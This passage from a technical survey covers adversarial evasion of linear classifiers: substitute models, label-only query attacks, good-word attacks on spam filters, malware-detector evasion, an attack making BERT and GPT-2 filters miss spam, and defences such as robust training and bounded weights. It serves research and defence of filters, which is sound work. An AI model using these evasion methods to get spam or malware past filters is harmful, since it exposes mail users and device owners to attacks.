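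The other algorithm is a small neural network whose units square their inputs. It learns an ellipsoid as the boundary between points on a sphere of radius 1 and points on a sphere of radius 1.3. The data look the same from every angle, so the ellipsoid can come out rotated in any direction, and the attacker has to find its orientation. Głuch and Urbanke argue that this takes a number of queries at least proportional to d. They prove it only for a simplified pattern of errors, a single cap of the sphere with a random orientation, and rely on a conjecture to extend it to more complicated patterns. An ellipsoid takes about d² numbers to describe, so they expect about d² queries to be enough.

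They also prove that, under certain conditions, more accurate classifiers require more queries, but the bound grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy. They cite a network trained on the spheres in 500 dimensions that has an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰ but misclassifies about half of all inputs after a small change. Even if mistakes are equally likely at every input, which is the most favorable assumption, their bound for this network is only 64 queries.

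For linear classifiers, they only conjecture that a polynomial number of queries is enough on natural problems. The attacks by Lowd and Meek also suggest this. But the definition also makes linear classifiers look weak because anyone who knows how the data are distributed already knows roughly what the weights will be, without making any queries.

### What a substitute classifier gives away

A simple model shows how good an attacker's guess can be without any queries. Suppose harmful inputs have mean μ, harmless inputs have mean −μ, and each feature varies independently with standard deviation σ. The best linear classifier then has weights proportional to μ. Let ‖μ‖ = 3σ, so the average margin is 3σ, as before.

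The attacker collects n labelled examples. He adds up the harmful ones, subtracts the harmless ones and divides by n. The result is μ plus an error with a standard deviation of σ/√n in each feature. Over d features, the error has a length of about σ√(d/n), and with many features it is almost exactly perpendicular to μ. The substitute's weights therefore have a component of 3σ in the right direction and σ√(d/n) in a useless one, which gives

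alignment ≈ 3 / √(9 + d/n)

For 10,000 features, the results are:

| Training examples | Alignment | Miss rate with a budget of 3σ | Budget that gets half through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.29 | 1.6% | 10.4σ |
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 17% | 4.4σ |
| 10,000 | 0.95 | 44% | 3.2σ |

With 1,000 examples, the attacker has ten times as many weights to estimate as examples, but still achieves more than two-thirds of the white-box score drop. Errors in individual weights largely cancel when the attacker moves all the features together, so no single estimate needs to be accurate.

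Comparing this formula with the one for label-only probes also shows that one labelled example improves the alignment as much as 9π/2, or about 14, random probes. This is because a probe's component along w has an average size of 0.80 standard deviations, whereas an example's component along μ averages 3. The advantage shrinks when the classes are closer together. If ‖μ‖ were only σ, an example would improve the alignment as much as about 1.6 probes, and 10,000 examples would give an alignment of 0.71.

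An attacker with a good substitute gains little from a modest number of queries. Suppose a substitute built from 1,000 examples has an alignment of 0.69. The attacker measures the true score along the substitute's direction and 1,000 random directions perpendicular to it, which recovers about a tenth of the squared length of the component he was missing. The alignment rises to √(0.69² + 0.1 × (1 − 0.69²)), or about 0.73. Without the substitute, the same queries would have raised it from 0 to 0.32.

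The table assumes that the real classifier has the ideal weights, but it was also trained on a limited number of examples. If the two training sets are independent, the errors in the two classifiers' weights are independent too, and the alignment between the classifiers is the product of their alignments with μ. Two classifiers trained on 10,000 examples each have an alignment of 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90, while two trained on 1,000 each have an alignment of 0.47.

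In this model, training a classifier on less data makes its weights harder to guess but does not protect it against the average harmful input. The errors that turn the weights away from μ reduce the classifier's average margin and the attacker's score drop by the same factor. When the weights have an alignment of 0.69 with μ, the margin falls from 3σ to about 2.1σ, but the attacker needs the same change as before to bring the average harmful input to the boundary.

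The model also shows why Głuch and Urbanke's attacker has an easy time with linear classifiers. He knows the distribution, so he knows μ exactly. Against a classifier trained on 10,000 examples, he has an alignment of 0.95 before sending a single query, which is more than enough to cause half the white-box error. (Gaussian classes overlap slightly, which their definition doesn't allow, but this hardly affects the argument.)

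### Substitutes for a malware detector

Biggio and colleagues repeated their keyword attack on PDF malware detectors, this time without giving the attacker the weights. The attacker knew the features and the type of classifier, and had 100 files, a fifth as many as the designer had used for training. He submitted these files to the detector, used its classifications as labels and trained an SVM on them. The researchers trained five of these substitutes for each detector and averaged the results over five random splits of the data.

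The attacks planned on the substitutes succeeded only slightly less often than those planned with full knowledge. The results were similar when the attacker used the true labels instead of the detector's verdicts, because the detector was right about almost every file.

This is roughly what the Gaussian model predicts. The files had about 100 features, so the attacker had about one example per feature, and for classes 3σ from the midpoint the formula gives an alignment of 0.95. That figure is only a guide, because keyword counts aren't Gaussian and the separation is unknown. The attack was also easier than a general ℓ2 attack. It repeatedly adds whichever keyword helps most, so the substitute only has to identify one or two useful keywords, and errors in its other weights don't matter.

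The setting favored the attacker in one way, because his 100 files came from the same collection as the designer's training files. A real attacker may have to use files from elsewhere.

Biggio and colleagues also tried an attack that makes the file resemble known harmless files as well as lowering its score on the substitute, since a substitute should be more reliable near its training examples. Against the linear SVM, this made the attack less successful whether or not the attacker knew the weights. A given change lowers a linear score by the same amount everywhere, so the attacker used some of the allowed changes on a resemblance he didn't need. The resemblance did help against some nonlinear detectors, where an attack that followed only the score could get stuck.

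### Alignment measured on handwritten digits

Demontis and colleagues tested the cosine formula by measuring both the alignment and the damage on classifiers that told handwritten 8s from 9s. They trained the target on 5,900 images and the substitutes on a separate 5,900, and the attacker sent no queries to the target. They attacked 1,000 test images with ℓ2 budgets of up to 5 and repeated everything ten times.

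They trained each type of classifier with weak and with strong regularization. For the linear SVMs, the weak setting was C = 100 and the strong one C = 0.01. Without an attack, both made errors on 2% to 3% of images. The table gives their error rates under attack:

| Target SVM | Attack planned on | Alignment | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak regularization | The target itself | 1 | 96% | 100% | 100% |
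| Weak regularization | Strongly regularized SVM | 0.32 | 28% | 80% | 100% |
| Weak regularization | Weakly regularized SVM | 0.14 | 9% | 27% | 83% |
| Strong regularization | The target itself | 1 | 19% | 79% | 100% |
| Strong regularization | Strongly regularized SVM | 0.88 | 14% | 70% | 100% |
| Strong regularization | Weakly regularized SVM | 0.35 | 5% | 11% | 72% |

If the formula is right, the error rate for a given target should depend only on the product of budget and alignment. The figures fit this prediction closely. Against the weakly regularized target, a budget of 1 at an alignment of 0.32 and a budget of 2 at 0.14 are both equivalent to a white-box budget of about 0.3, and they cause error rates of 28% and 27%. A budget of 2 at 0.32 and a budget of 5 at 0.14 are equivalent to about 0.64 and 0.70, and cause error rates of 80% and 83%. Against the other target, a budget of 2 at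 0.88 and a budget of 5 at 0.35 are both equivalent to about 1.75, and cause error rates of 70% and 72%.

Two weakly regularized SVMs trained on similar data have an alignment of only 0.14, even though both classify about 97% of images correctly. Weak regularization lets the weights fit chance features of the training images, which differ between the two sets. Strong regularization prevents most of this fitting, so strongly regularized substitutes work better against both targets.

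The rule that alignments multiply also fits, at least within one family of classifiers. Two weakly regularized SVMs have an alignment of 0.14, and two strongly regularized ones have 0.88. If each classifier's weights are a shared direction plus independent errors, the alignment between a weakly and a strongly regularized SVM should be √(0.14 × 0.88) = 0.35. The measured values are 0.32 and 0.35, depending on which is the target. The rule fails for ridge classifiers, which fit the labels by least squares. It predicts 0.40 between a weakly regularized ridge classifier and a strongly regularized SVM, but the measured value is 0.26. A different training loss apparently leads to a different direction, and an attacker can't correct for it by collecting more data.

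The attack can still succeed despite this. At ε = 2, examples crafted against the strongly regularized SVM caused error rates of 87% and 88% in two ridge classifiers, 81% and 82% in two logistic regressions, and 59% and 68% in two neural networks. The ridge classifiers had such small margins that even a poorly aligned attack succeeded.

Keeping the weights secret hides much of the difference between fragile and robust classifiers. At ε = 1, a white-box attacker raises the error rate to 96% for the weakly regularized SVM and 19% for the strongly regularized one. An attacker using the best SVM substitute raises it to only 28% and 14%. A designer who tested only with substitutes would see a modest difference between the two, although the weakly regularized SVM would fail almost completely if its weights leaked.

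Demontis and colleagues also trained the substitutes on only a fifth of the attacker's images. Attacks computed on the strongly regularized SVM became slightly less effective, with error rates in the two target SVMs at ε = 2 falling from 80% and 70% to 72% and 66%. Attacks computed on the weakly regularized SVM became more effective, and the error rates rose from 27% and 11% to 52% and 35%. This is possibly because fitting unusual images distorts the weights of a weakly regularized SVM, and a larger set contains more of them. If so, additional data helps an attacker only when he regularizes the substitute enough.

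Alignment is less predictive in other norms. Across all pairs of substitutes and targets, including nonlinear ones, the correlation between alignment and the ratio of black-box to white-box error was 0.91 for the digits. The researchers repeated the experiment with Android malware, using 5,000 features that each record whether an app contains a particular item, such as a permission or web address. The attacker could only add features, up to a limit, and the correlation was 0.69. The cosine depends on all the weights, but this attacker uses only the features with the most helpful ones. Two classifiers can share those features even if thousands of their other weights differ.

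### Directions that work against many classifiers

An attack that is ideal for one classifier can be useless against another that agrees with it on all the training data. Suppose the training set has a harmful example at (a, b) = (1, 0) and a harmless one at (−1, 0). The rules a + b > 0 and a − b > 0 both classify the two examples correctly. The best ℓ2 attack on a + b > 0 lowers a and b by the same amount, which doesn't change a − b. Lowering only a works against both rules, with an alignment of 0.71 with each.

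*A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos, 2018) proves that such a shared direction always exists when a linear classifier can separate the training examples perfectly. The direction is the weight vector of the maximum-margin SVM, which in this example is the rule a > 0. Moving harmful examples against it lowers their score under every linear classifier that makes no training errors.

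The proof relies on the standard result that an SVM's weight vector is a weighted sum of the training examples closest to its boundary, with plus signs for the harmful examples, minus signs for the harmless ones, and the same total weight for each class. Any other error-free classifier scores the harmful examples above its threshold and the harmless ones below it, so its weight vector must point at least partly in the same direction as the SVM's. Their alignment is at least the other classifier's smallest margin on the training examples divided by the SVM's smallest margin. For a + b > 0, this minimum is 0.71/1, which equals the alignment found above.

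This minimum can be very small. Add a harmful example at (5, 10). The SVM still learns a > 0, but the rule 0.01a + b > 0 also classifies all three examples correctly, and its alignment with the SVM is only 0.01. The new example scores 10.05 under this rule, so an attacker who lowers only a must lower it by 1,005. Replacing 0.01 with 0.001 raises the necessary step to 10,005, and smaller positive coefficients raise it without limit, so no fixed step works for every training example and every error-free classifier. Charles and colleagues conclude that one does, but their proof supports this only for the example closest to each classifier's boundary.

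Charles and colleagues extend the result to two classifiers that are trained on independent samples and may both make some errors. With high probability, one direction works against both classifiers on a large part of both training sets. If each set has 10,000 examples, 5% of them are misclassified or too close to the boundary, and the length of a typical input times the length of the weight vector is at most 10, the theorem covers at least 58% of each set.

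This guarantee is weak for linear classifiers because a direction counts as working if a step of any length along it changes the label, so any direction with a positive alignment qualifies. An attacker who knows two weight vectors can scale them to the same length, add them, and move against the sum, which lowers both scores unless the vectors are exactly opposite. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why attacks with small budgets transfer. The two weakly regularized SVMs in the digit experiment had such a shared direction, but an attacker who used one as a substitute for the other still needed about seven times the white-box budget.

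## Spam filters attacked with and without the weights

Two 2005 papers by Lowd and Meek allow a comparison of access levels on real mail. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* counts how many innocent words a spammer has to add to get a message past a filter, first without any feedback and then with queries. *Adversarial Learning*, in which they proved their results on yes-or-no queries, also tests the method for binary features on filters trained from the same data.

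### Two filters trained on Hotmail messages

The data came from Hotmail users who had volunteered to label some of their messages as spam or legitimate. The training set had 500,000 messages from before May 2004. Almost 290,000 features, including words in the subject or body and many header properties, occurred in at least ten of these messages. In the good-word study, the test set was 10,000 messages that other users received in the first week of May.

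Lowd and Meek trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter (logistic regression), and set each threshold so that the filter flagged 10% of legitimate mail. That rate would be unacceptable for a mail service, but the true rate was lower because the volunteers had mislabelled some messages. At these thresholds, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes. Both filters were easier to attack when the limit was 5%, as expected, because a higher threshold is closer to the score of every message it still flags.

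To make the two filters' weights comparable, the good-word study rescales each filter so that the median blocked spam scores 1 above the threshold. Adding a word with a weight of −0.01 then closes 1% of that message's gap to the threshold, and adding words whose weights sum to −1 closes all of it. Half of the blocked spam has a gap no larger than this, so the same words get about half of it through. The number of words needed to do this is the budget at which margin collapse begins, as this report uses the term.

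The study doesn't include a white-box attack, but its summary of the weights can be used to calculate the minimum number of words one would need. The most negative weight is −0.1329 in the naive Bayes filter and −0.6346 in the maximum entropy filter. Dividing 1 by the size of these weights gives 7.5 and 1.6, so an attacker who knows the weights needs at least 8 words against naive Bayes and 2 against maximum entropy. The actual number may be higher because each feature counts only once, so the attacker would have to follow the best word with weaker ones, and because the most negative feature may be a header property that the attacker can't add by typing.

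### Attacks without queries

Random dictionary words don't help spam get past either filter, because on average they have slightly positive weights and make a message look more like spam. Graham-Cumming had already suggested that this happens because spammers had been padding their messages with random words and the filters had learned from those messages. Wittel and Wu, however, got spam past another filter, SpamBayes, by adding 100 random words or 50 common ones. As Graham-Cumming later noted, critics objected that their test messages had very little header information, which most such filters rely on.

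Common English words have small negative weights on average. The median spam message needed between 845 and 2,110 of them to get past the filter, depending on the source of the word list.

The best method without queries compares how often a word occurs in ordinary English with how often it occurs in spam. Lowd and Meek took the spam from a public archive and used four collections of ordinary English, none of them email. They kept the words with the highest ratios and calculated from the average weight how many the median spam would need:

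| Source of ordinary English | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters news articles from 1987 | 112 | 735 |
| Written British English | 133 | 305 |
| Spoken British English | 159 | 256 |
| USENET discussions from 1992 | 257 | 149 |

This is a crude substitute classifier. Naive Bayes computes its weights from nearly the same ratios, which probably explains why three of the four lists work better against it. An attacker with the filter's training data and settings could reproduce the naive Bayes weights exactly.

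The study's main figure for attacks without queries is 150 words or fewer, which assumes the spammer uses the best word list for each filter. A spammer with no feedback can't tell which list is best, and the best one for naive Bayes is the worst for maximum entropy. If he doesn't know which kind of filter he faces, his safest choice is the list from spoken English, which requires adding 256 words.

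### Attacks with queries

An attacker who can see only the filter's labels first searches for two messages that differ by one word, one flagged as spam and the other not. The flagged message is barely over the boundary, so the attacker adds dictionary words to it, one at a time. Any word that gets the message through must have a negative weight large enough to close the small remaining gap. Finding a list of such words took an average of 3,083 queries against naive Bayes and 4,262 against maximum entropy.

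A longer version ranks the good words by testing them against spammy words. The attacker adds a spammy word to the barely flagged message, then tries each good word with it. If the message gets through, the good word outweighs the spammy one. The attacker repeats this with different spammy words to narrow the list to the strongest good words.

| Access | Words, naive Bayes | Words, maximum entropy | Queries |
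|---|---|---|---|
| Weights known (lower bound) | 8 | 2 | None |
| Labels, strongest words | 29 | 9 | 61,982 and 68,987 |
| Labels, first words found | 59 | 20 | 3,083 and 4,262 |
| No queries, best list for each filter | 112 | 149 | None |
| No queries, random words | Never succeeds | Never succeeds | None |

The gap between the first two rows is partly an artifact. The query attacks collected at least 100 words per run, so the figures 29 and 9 appear to come from the average weight of a long list. Against maximum entropy, the best few words on that list would probably do better than 9.

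Against the maximum entropy filter, a few thousand queries reduce the number of words the spammer needs from 149 to 20. Reducing it from 20 to 9 takes another 65,000 queries. Whether those are worthwhile depends on the size of the campaign, because the spammer can reuse the word list. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 queries reasonable for someone sending 10 million messages, while even 10,000 may be too many against a filter that protects only 1,000 accounts.

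Keeping the weights secret matters much more for the maximum entropy filter than for naive Bayes. The number of words an attacker needs falls by a factor of about 75 for maximum entropy and 14 for naive Bayes between the best attack without queries and the white-box limit. In tests without queries, maximum entropy looks like the safer filter on three of the four lists, but that result is wrong for any attacker who can send test messages. The weakly regularized SVM in the digit experiments had the same problem.

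### Disguising a single message

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek looked for the fewest edits that would disguise one particular spam, whereas a good-word list is meant to work on many messages. Adding a word or obfuscating one (typically by a change such as "vi@gra" for "Viagra") counts as one edit. The attacker could use 23,000 dictionary words, the 1,000 most common of the English words in the training mail, or 1,000 random ones. Lowd and Meek ran each combination of filter and word list 1,000 times and compared the result with the true minimum, which they found with the greedy white-box attack.

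| Filter and available words | Median edits | Median ratio to the minimum | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, dictionary | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Naive Bayes, common words | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Naive Bayes, random words | 31 | 1.120 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Maximum entropy, dictionary | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Maximum entropy, common words | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
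| Maximum entropy, random words | 12 | 1.158 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

With enough queries, then, yes-or-no answers are nearly as good as the weights. Dividing the medians suggests that an attacker with the weights and the whole dictionary would have needed roughly 20 edits instead of 23 against naive Bayes, and 9 instead of 10 against maximum entropy. (Medians don't divide exactly, so these are only estimates.)

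The small word lists save many queries. Against the maximum entropy filter, cutting the dictionary to 1,000 random words reduces the median number of queries by a factor of 13 and adds only two edits. A random sample apparently contains enough good words that the attacker doesn't need the best ones in the language. This is consistent with the failure of random words in the other study, because here the attacker tests the words and keeps only those that help.

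The table leaves out the runs in which the attacker never found a boundary pair, which were 16.3% of those against naive Bayes and 27.6% of those against maximum entropy. The attacker could change only the words in the body during this search, and other features apparently decided the label. Lowd and Meek expect that a real attacker would succeed by editing the subject line or starting from another pair of messages. That seems likely, but they didn't test it.

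A successful run with the full dictionary typically took 119,000 queries to disguise one spam message from the maximum entropy filter. That many queries would be enough to build about 28 of the quick good-word lists, each of them reusable.

### Why the more accurate filter was easier to attack

The average negative weight is almost the same in the two filters, −0.024 for naive Bayes and −0.023 for maximum entropy, but the most negative weight in the maximum entropy filter is nearly five times as large as the one in naive Bayes. The average is irrelevant to an attacker who can find the words with the most negative weights.

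The difference comes from training. Naive Bayes sets each word's weight from that word's frequencies alone, whereas maximum entropy adjusts all the weights together to get the labels right. Suppose ten phrases always appear together in one kind of spam, and each on its own would justify a score of 2. Naive Bayes treats them as independent evidence and gives the message 20. Maximum entropy can learn to treat them as one piece of evidence and give them 2 in total, which is more accurate. If the threshold is 0, one innocent word with a weight of −2 closes the whole gap in the maximum entropy filter, but the spammer needs ten such words to close it in naive Bayes. This is probably not the whole explanation, but it shows how the same change can make a filter more accurate and reduce its margin.

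Lowd and Meek also retrained the maximum entropy filter with stronger regularization, which penalizes large weights and so makes the weights more even. Each attack then needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still easier to evade than naive Bayes.

### Retraining on the attacks

Frequent retraining was the only response that Lowd and Meek found effective. To test it, they took lists of 1,000 good words from the query attacks and added random words from a list to each spam until it got through or they had added 100 words. Against the original filters, the quick lists cut the amount of spam that naive Bayes blocked by 63% and the amount that maximum entropy blocked by 99.8%. The lists of strongest words cut these amounts by 87% and 99.9%.

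They then modified the spam in half of the test messages in the same way, added these messages to the training data with extra weight, and tested on the other half. Both filters now blocked as much attacked spam as they had blocked ordinary spam before, to within 1.4%, because words that spammers overuse stop being good words.

The test favored the retrained filters in two ways. Lowd and Meek chose the extra weight by looking at performance on the test data and, more seriously, the attacker kept using the old lists. A spammer who noticed that his messages had stopped arriving could query the new filter and build another list, which took only a few thousand queries on the original filters. Retraining therefore works only if the filter's operator is faster than the spammer, which Lowd and Meek say they assume and hope is the case.

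Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, repeated the test on a public collection of 36,674 messages. They sorted the messages by date and tested each filter on newer mail than it was trained on. When they added 500 good words to half of the spam in the test data, the share of spam that logistic regression caught fell from 98.6% to 56.7%. Adding 10 good words to half of the training spam raised that share to about 75%. With 30 or more, the filter began to treat the good words as signs of spam. They warn that this defense works only when the attack uses the same good words as the training messages, and in their experiment both came from one list of 1,000.

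### Judging parts of a message separately

Jorgensen and colleagues propose a filter that does not need to have seen the attack before. A linear filter adds all the words in a message into one sum, so innocent words in one paragraph can cancel spammy words in another. Their filter instead divides each message into parts, scores each part with logistic regression, and treats the message as legitimate only if every part is. It multiplies the parts' probabilities of being legitimate to get the probability for the whole message. If one part has a 5% chance of being legitimate, adding words that raise another part to 99% still leaves the message at about 5%.

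The best of the four ways of dividing a message sorts its words into spammy, neutral and innocent groups by their frequencies in the training mail. Added good words then fall into the innocent group, where they can't offset the spammy group. A simpler method cuts the message in half. The table gives the share of spam that each filter caught. In the first two columns, the threshold keeps legitimate mail to 10% of everything flagged.

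| Filter | No added words | 500 words added to half the spam | Every useful word added to all spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98.6% | 56.7% | 5.7% |
| Naive Bayes | 98.4% | 50.0% | 5.5% |
| SVM | 98.4% | 53.1% | 3.4% |
| Message cut in half | 97.2% | 67.3% | 41.6% |
| Words sorted into groups | 96.3% | 92.7% | 74.3% |

Only half of the spam in the middle column contains added words, so a figure of 50% means naive Bayes missed nearly all of the attacked messages. The attacker didn't know which 500 features the filters used, and only about a tenth of his words were among them, but that still left about 50 useful words per message. On the Hotmail filters, every query attack except the quick one against naive Bayes needed fewer words than that.

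In the last column, the attacker has the training data and the list of features. The filter that sorts words into groups still catches 74% of spam, but 23% of the mail it flags is legitimate. Jorgensen and colleagues consider all the filters defeated in this test.

They also tried ignoring innocent words. No added word can then lower the score, just as no addition could evade the two-feature rule 3a + 4b. Logistic regression trained only on spammy words was unaffected by the attack, but it caught at most 72% of spam, because much of the filter's accuracy comes from innocent words.

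When the attacker scattered his 500 words through the message instead of adding them at the end, the share of spam caught by cutting messages in half fell from 67% to 51%. Sorting by word type doesn't depend on position, so scattering the words made no difference to it. Its more likely weakness is obfuscation, where a spammer misspells his spammy words and so attacks the spammy group directly. Jorgensen and colleagues did not test this.

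### Evidence from current mail filters

The word counts from 2005 describe two experimental filters trained on mail from 2004, so they aren't estimates for a mail service today. Adding irrelevant text is still common. *Too salty to handle*, by Talos, the security research group of Cisco, which sells an email filter, reports that attackers widely used hidden text between March 2024 and July 2025. The filter processes this text but the recipient can't see it, for example because the font size is zero or the text matches the background color. One phishing message in English contained hidden French words, which misled Microsoft's language detection.

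A spammer who hides the added words can use more of them. In 2005, adding 1,000 words made a message noticeably longer, so a spammer had good reason to look for the best 20. If the recipient never sees the words, adding 1,000 is hardly worse for the spammer than adding 20, and a poorly chosen list may be enough. But hidden text is itself evidence of spam. Cisco Talos found concealed content far more often in spam than in legitimate mail, and recommends removing it before the message is filtered. Talos gives examples of what attackers do, but no figures for how many of these messages get through.

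Neural filters can also be evaded, at least in the laboratory. Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, trained six of them on public collections of mail. The attacker queried one filter, a recurrent network, for the spam score of each individual word, then deleted high-scoring words from the spam. On messages from the Enron collection, this raised the recurrent network's miss rate from 1% to 72%. The same deletions raised the miss rate from 1% to 46% in a convolutional network and to 42% in a simpler network, neither of which the attacker had queried. (These rates come from the published counts, which list missed spam as "false positives".) Deleting the most spammy words may also ruin the sales pitch. Replacing them with synonyms keeps more of the meaning, but these three filters then missed only 5% to 7% of the spam.

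Words chosen against a linear classifier can also mislead language models. Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, used a linear-style attack on an SVM's word features to find 11 good words in the Enron mail, several of them names connected with the company. They then added these words to spam and tested it on BERT and GPT-2, two small language models they had trained as filters. Both models missed about 1% of spam without the added words, but all of it when the words were at the start of the message. The miss rate was about a third when the words came after the first sentence, and only 3% to 5% when they came at the end.

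Tang and Li attribute the pattern to the way language models use earlier context. A simpler explanation is that their filters read only the first 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each message. Eleven unusual words at the start could fill most of that space, leaving little room for the spam, while the filters would never read words added at the end of a long message. Jorgensen and colleagues found a similar effect with a filter based on data compression. It seemed to resist added words when it read only the first 2,500 bytes of each message, but when it read 10,000 bytes, the share of spam it caught under attack fell to 63%.

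## Defences that widen the margin or limit what attackers learn

The operator of a filter can use training methods that choose weights which force the attacker to make larger changes. The operator can also hide scores, limit the rate of queries and ban accounts, which makes it harder for the attacker to discover which changes work but doesn't alter any input's margin.

### Training against the worst change within the budget

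A linear SVM learns by minimizing a quantity called the hinge loss. For a harmful training example with a score gap of g = w·x − T, the loss is 1 − g if the gap is below 1, and zero otherwise. For a harmless example, which ought to score below the threshold, it is 1 + g if g is above −1, and zero otherwise. With y = 1 for harmful examples and y = −1 for harmless ones, both cases fit into one formula:

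loss = max(0, 1 − y(w·x − T))

Now let an attacker change the example by up to ε before the classifier scores it. By the dual-norm argument from earlier, he can move the score in the wrong direction by exactly ε‖w‖\* and no further. The hinge loss never falls as the score moves in the wrong direction, so the same change also causes the largest loss:

worst loss = max(0, 1 − y(w·x − T) + ε‖w‖\*)

The rule 3a + 4b > 10 gives the harmful input (2, 2) a gap of 4 and therefore a loss of zero. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 1 can lower the score by 5, which leaves a gap of −1 and a loss of 2. A designer who minimizes the sum of these worst-case losses trains against the strongest possible attack without generating any attacked examples. Neural networks have no such formula for the worst-case loss, so their designers have to run attacks during training.

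If the designer multiplies the weights and threshold by s, the worst loss for (2, 2) becomes 1 − s(4 − 5ε), or zero if that is negative. Increasing s therefore brings the loss down to zero when the budget ε is below the input's margin of 0.8. Above 0.8, it only increases the loss, so training has to change the threshold or the direction of the weights instead.

This version also lets the attacker change harmless examples, although spammers don't disguise ordinary mail as spam. If the attacker changes only harmful examples, the designer can train against half the budget on both classes and then lower the threshold by (ε/2)‖w‖\*. This adds the same amount to every input's gap, which removes the unneeded protection from harmless examples and protects harmful ones against the full budget.

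### Where robust training and regularization coincide

Ordinary SVM training already penalizes large weights. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, prove that this penalty is itself a form of robust training. In their version the attacker has a single budget, c, which he divides among all the training examples. The worst total loss is then

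c‖w‖\* + the sum of the ordinary losses

so training against this attacker is the same as training with a penalty on the size of the weights.

Each unit of change raises the loss on one example by at most ‖w‖\*, so the whole budget c can add at most c‖w‖\*. If some example is already on the wrong side of the boundary, the attacker can reach that limit by using the whole budget on it, because its loss rises at the full rate from the first unit.

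If a classifier gets every example right, the attacker may be unable to raise the loss by as much as the formula predicts. For example, suppose the rule is x > 0, with a weight of 1 on a single feature, and the data are a harmful example at 3 and a harmless one at −3. Both losses are zero. A shared budget of 1 can move one example to a distance of 2 from the boundary, where its loss is still zero, but the formula predicts a loss of 1. Xu and colleagues therefore prove the equivalence only for data that no linear classifier can separate, and note that otherwise the penalty is an upper bound on the added loss.

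The shared budget matters more for evasion. With 10,000 training examples, a shared budget of c averages c/10,000 per example. A spammer has no such limit, since editing one message doesn't reduce how much he can edit the next. Giving every example the full c can raise the penalty 10,000-fold. Xu and colleagues regard this as far too conservative, and they are right for random disturbances in the data. But it is the correct model for an attacker who edits every message separately, so a designer can't assume that the usual regularization protects against any particular budget ε.

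Per-example robust training also penalizes the weights less as the classifier improves. While every example still has some loss, it adds ε‖w‖\* for each of them, which is a large regularization penalty. Once an example is far enough from the boundary to have no loss even under attack, it stops contributing to this penalty, whereas an ordinary penalty keeps shrinking the weights however well the examples are classified.

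### Weights for different attackers

In both versions the norm of the penalty depends on how the attacker pays for changes. Suppose four features and a score gap of 1, and compare a rule that puts all its weight on one feature with a rule that spreads it evenly:

| Weights | ℓ1 margin | ℓ2 margin | ℓ∞ margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (½, ½, ½, ½) | 2 | 1 | ½ |

The even weights double the margin against an ℓ1 attacker, whose total change is limited, and halve it against an ℓ∞ attacker, who can change every feature a little. An ℓ2 attacker needs the same change whether the weights are even or uneven. With 10,000 equal weights and the same ℓ2 length, the ℓ1 margin would be 100 and the ℓ∞ margin 0.01. A designer therefore has to decide which attacker to expect before choosing a penalty. Limiting the largest weight protects against ℓ1 attacks, and limiting the sum of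 the absolute weights protects against ℓ∞ attacks.

In *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) tested this on spam and malicious PDF files. They trained SVMs with five different penalties on 250 harmful and 250 harmless examples, then attacked them with full knowledge of the weights, counting the words or keywords changed. As the theory predicts, the SVM trained with a penalty on its largest weight lost accuracy most slowly.

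That SVM gives almost every feature some weight, which makes it slow on a small device and hard to interpret. A combined penalty, (1 − ρ)‖w‖₁ + ρ‖w‖∞, lets the designer set many weights to zero and keep the rest fairly even. In the tests, it gave reasonable security with far fewer features.

Demontis and colleagues measured the evenness of the weights as ‖w‖₁/(d‖w‖∞), where d is the number of features. This gives 1 for the even rule in the table and ¼ for the other. The measure was misleading on the PDF files, where the SVM with the combined penalty had less even weights than the standard SVM but resisted attack better. They point out that the PDF attacker could only add keywords, while the measure counts every weight. Weights that raise the score are useless to such an attacker, so it doesn't matter how uneven they are.

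Against ℓ∞ attackers, who make small changes everywhere, concentrating on a few features can be a defense. *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* (Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) puts a "sparsifying front end" before the classifier, which keeps only the few components needed to describe the input. This removes most of a change spread thinly over the whole input. A follow-up, *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* (2018), proves that when K of N components describe the input, the attack's effect on the score falls to roughly K/N of its original size. If 40 of an image's 784 components describe it well, about 5% of the effect would remain. The proof assumes randomly distributed weights, so it covers typical classifiers but doesn't guarantee the result for a particular one. The front end would probably do little against a spammer,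 who makes a few large changes, because it is designed to keep changes of that kind.

### Even weights in an Android malware detector

The most detailed test of evenly spread weights used Drebin, a malware detector that runs on the phone and inspects an app without executing it. Each feature records whether the app contains a particular item, such as a permission, system call or web address, and a linear SVM classifies the app from these features. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, trained Drebin on 30,000 apps from a collection of 121,329 harmless and 5,615 malicious ones, using the 10,000 most informative features. They then trained a second version, Sec-SVM, in which every weight had to stay between a lower and an upper limit.

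They chose the limits by trying several values and scoring each on detection without an attack plus a small bonus for detection under attack. The averages over ten runs, with each detector set to flag 1% of harmless apps, were:

| | Standard SVM | Sec-SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Largest weight | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Changed features that cut detection to 60% | 2 | 15 |

The attacker in this table knows the weights. The paper describes the gain as about tenfold, though 15 divided by 2 is 7.5. Without an attack, Sec-SVM detected slightly less malware than the standard SVM.

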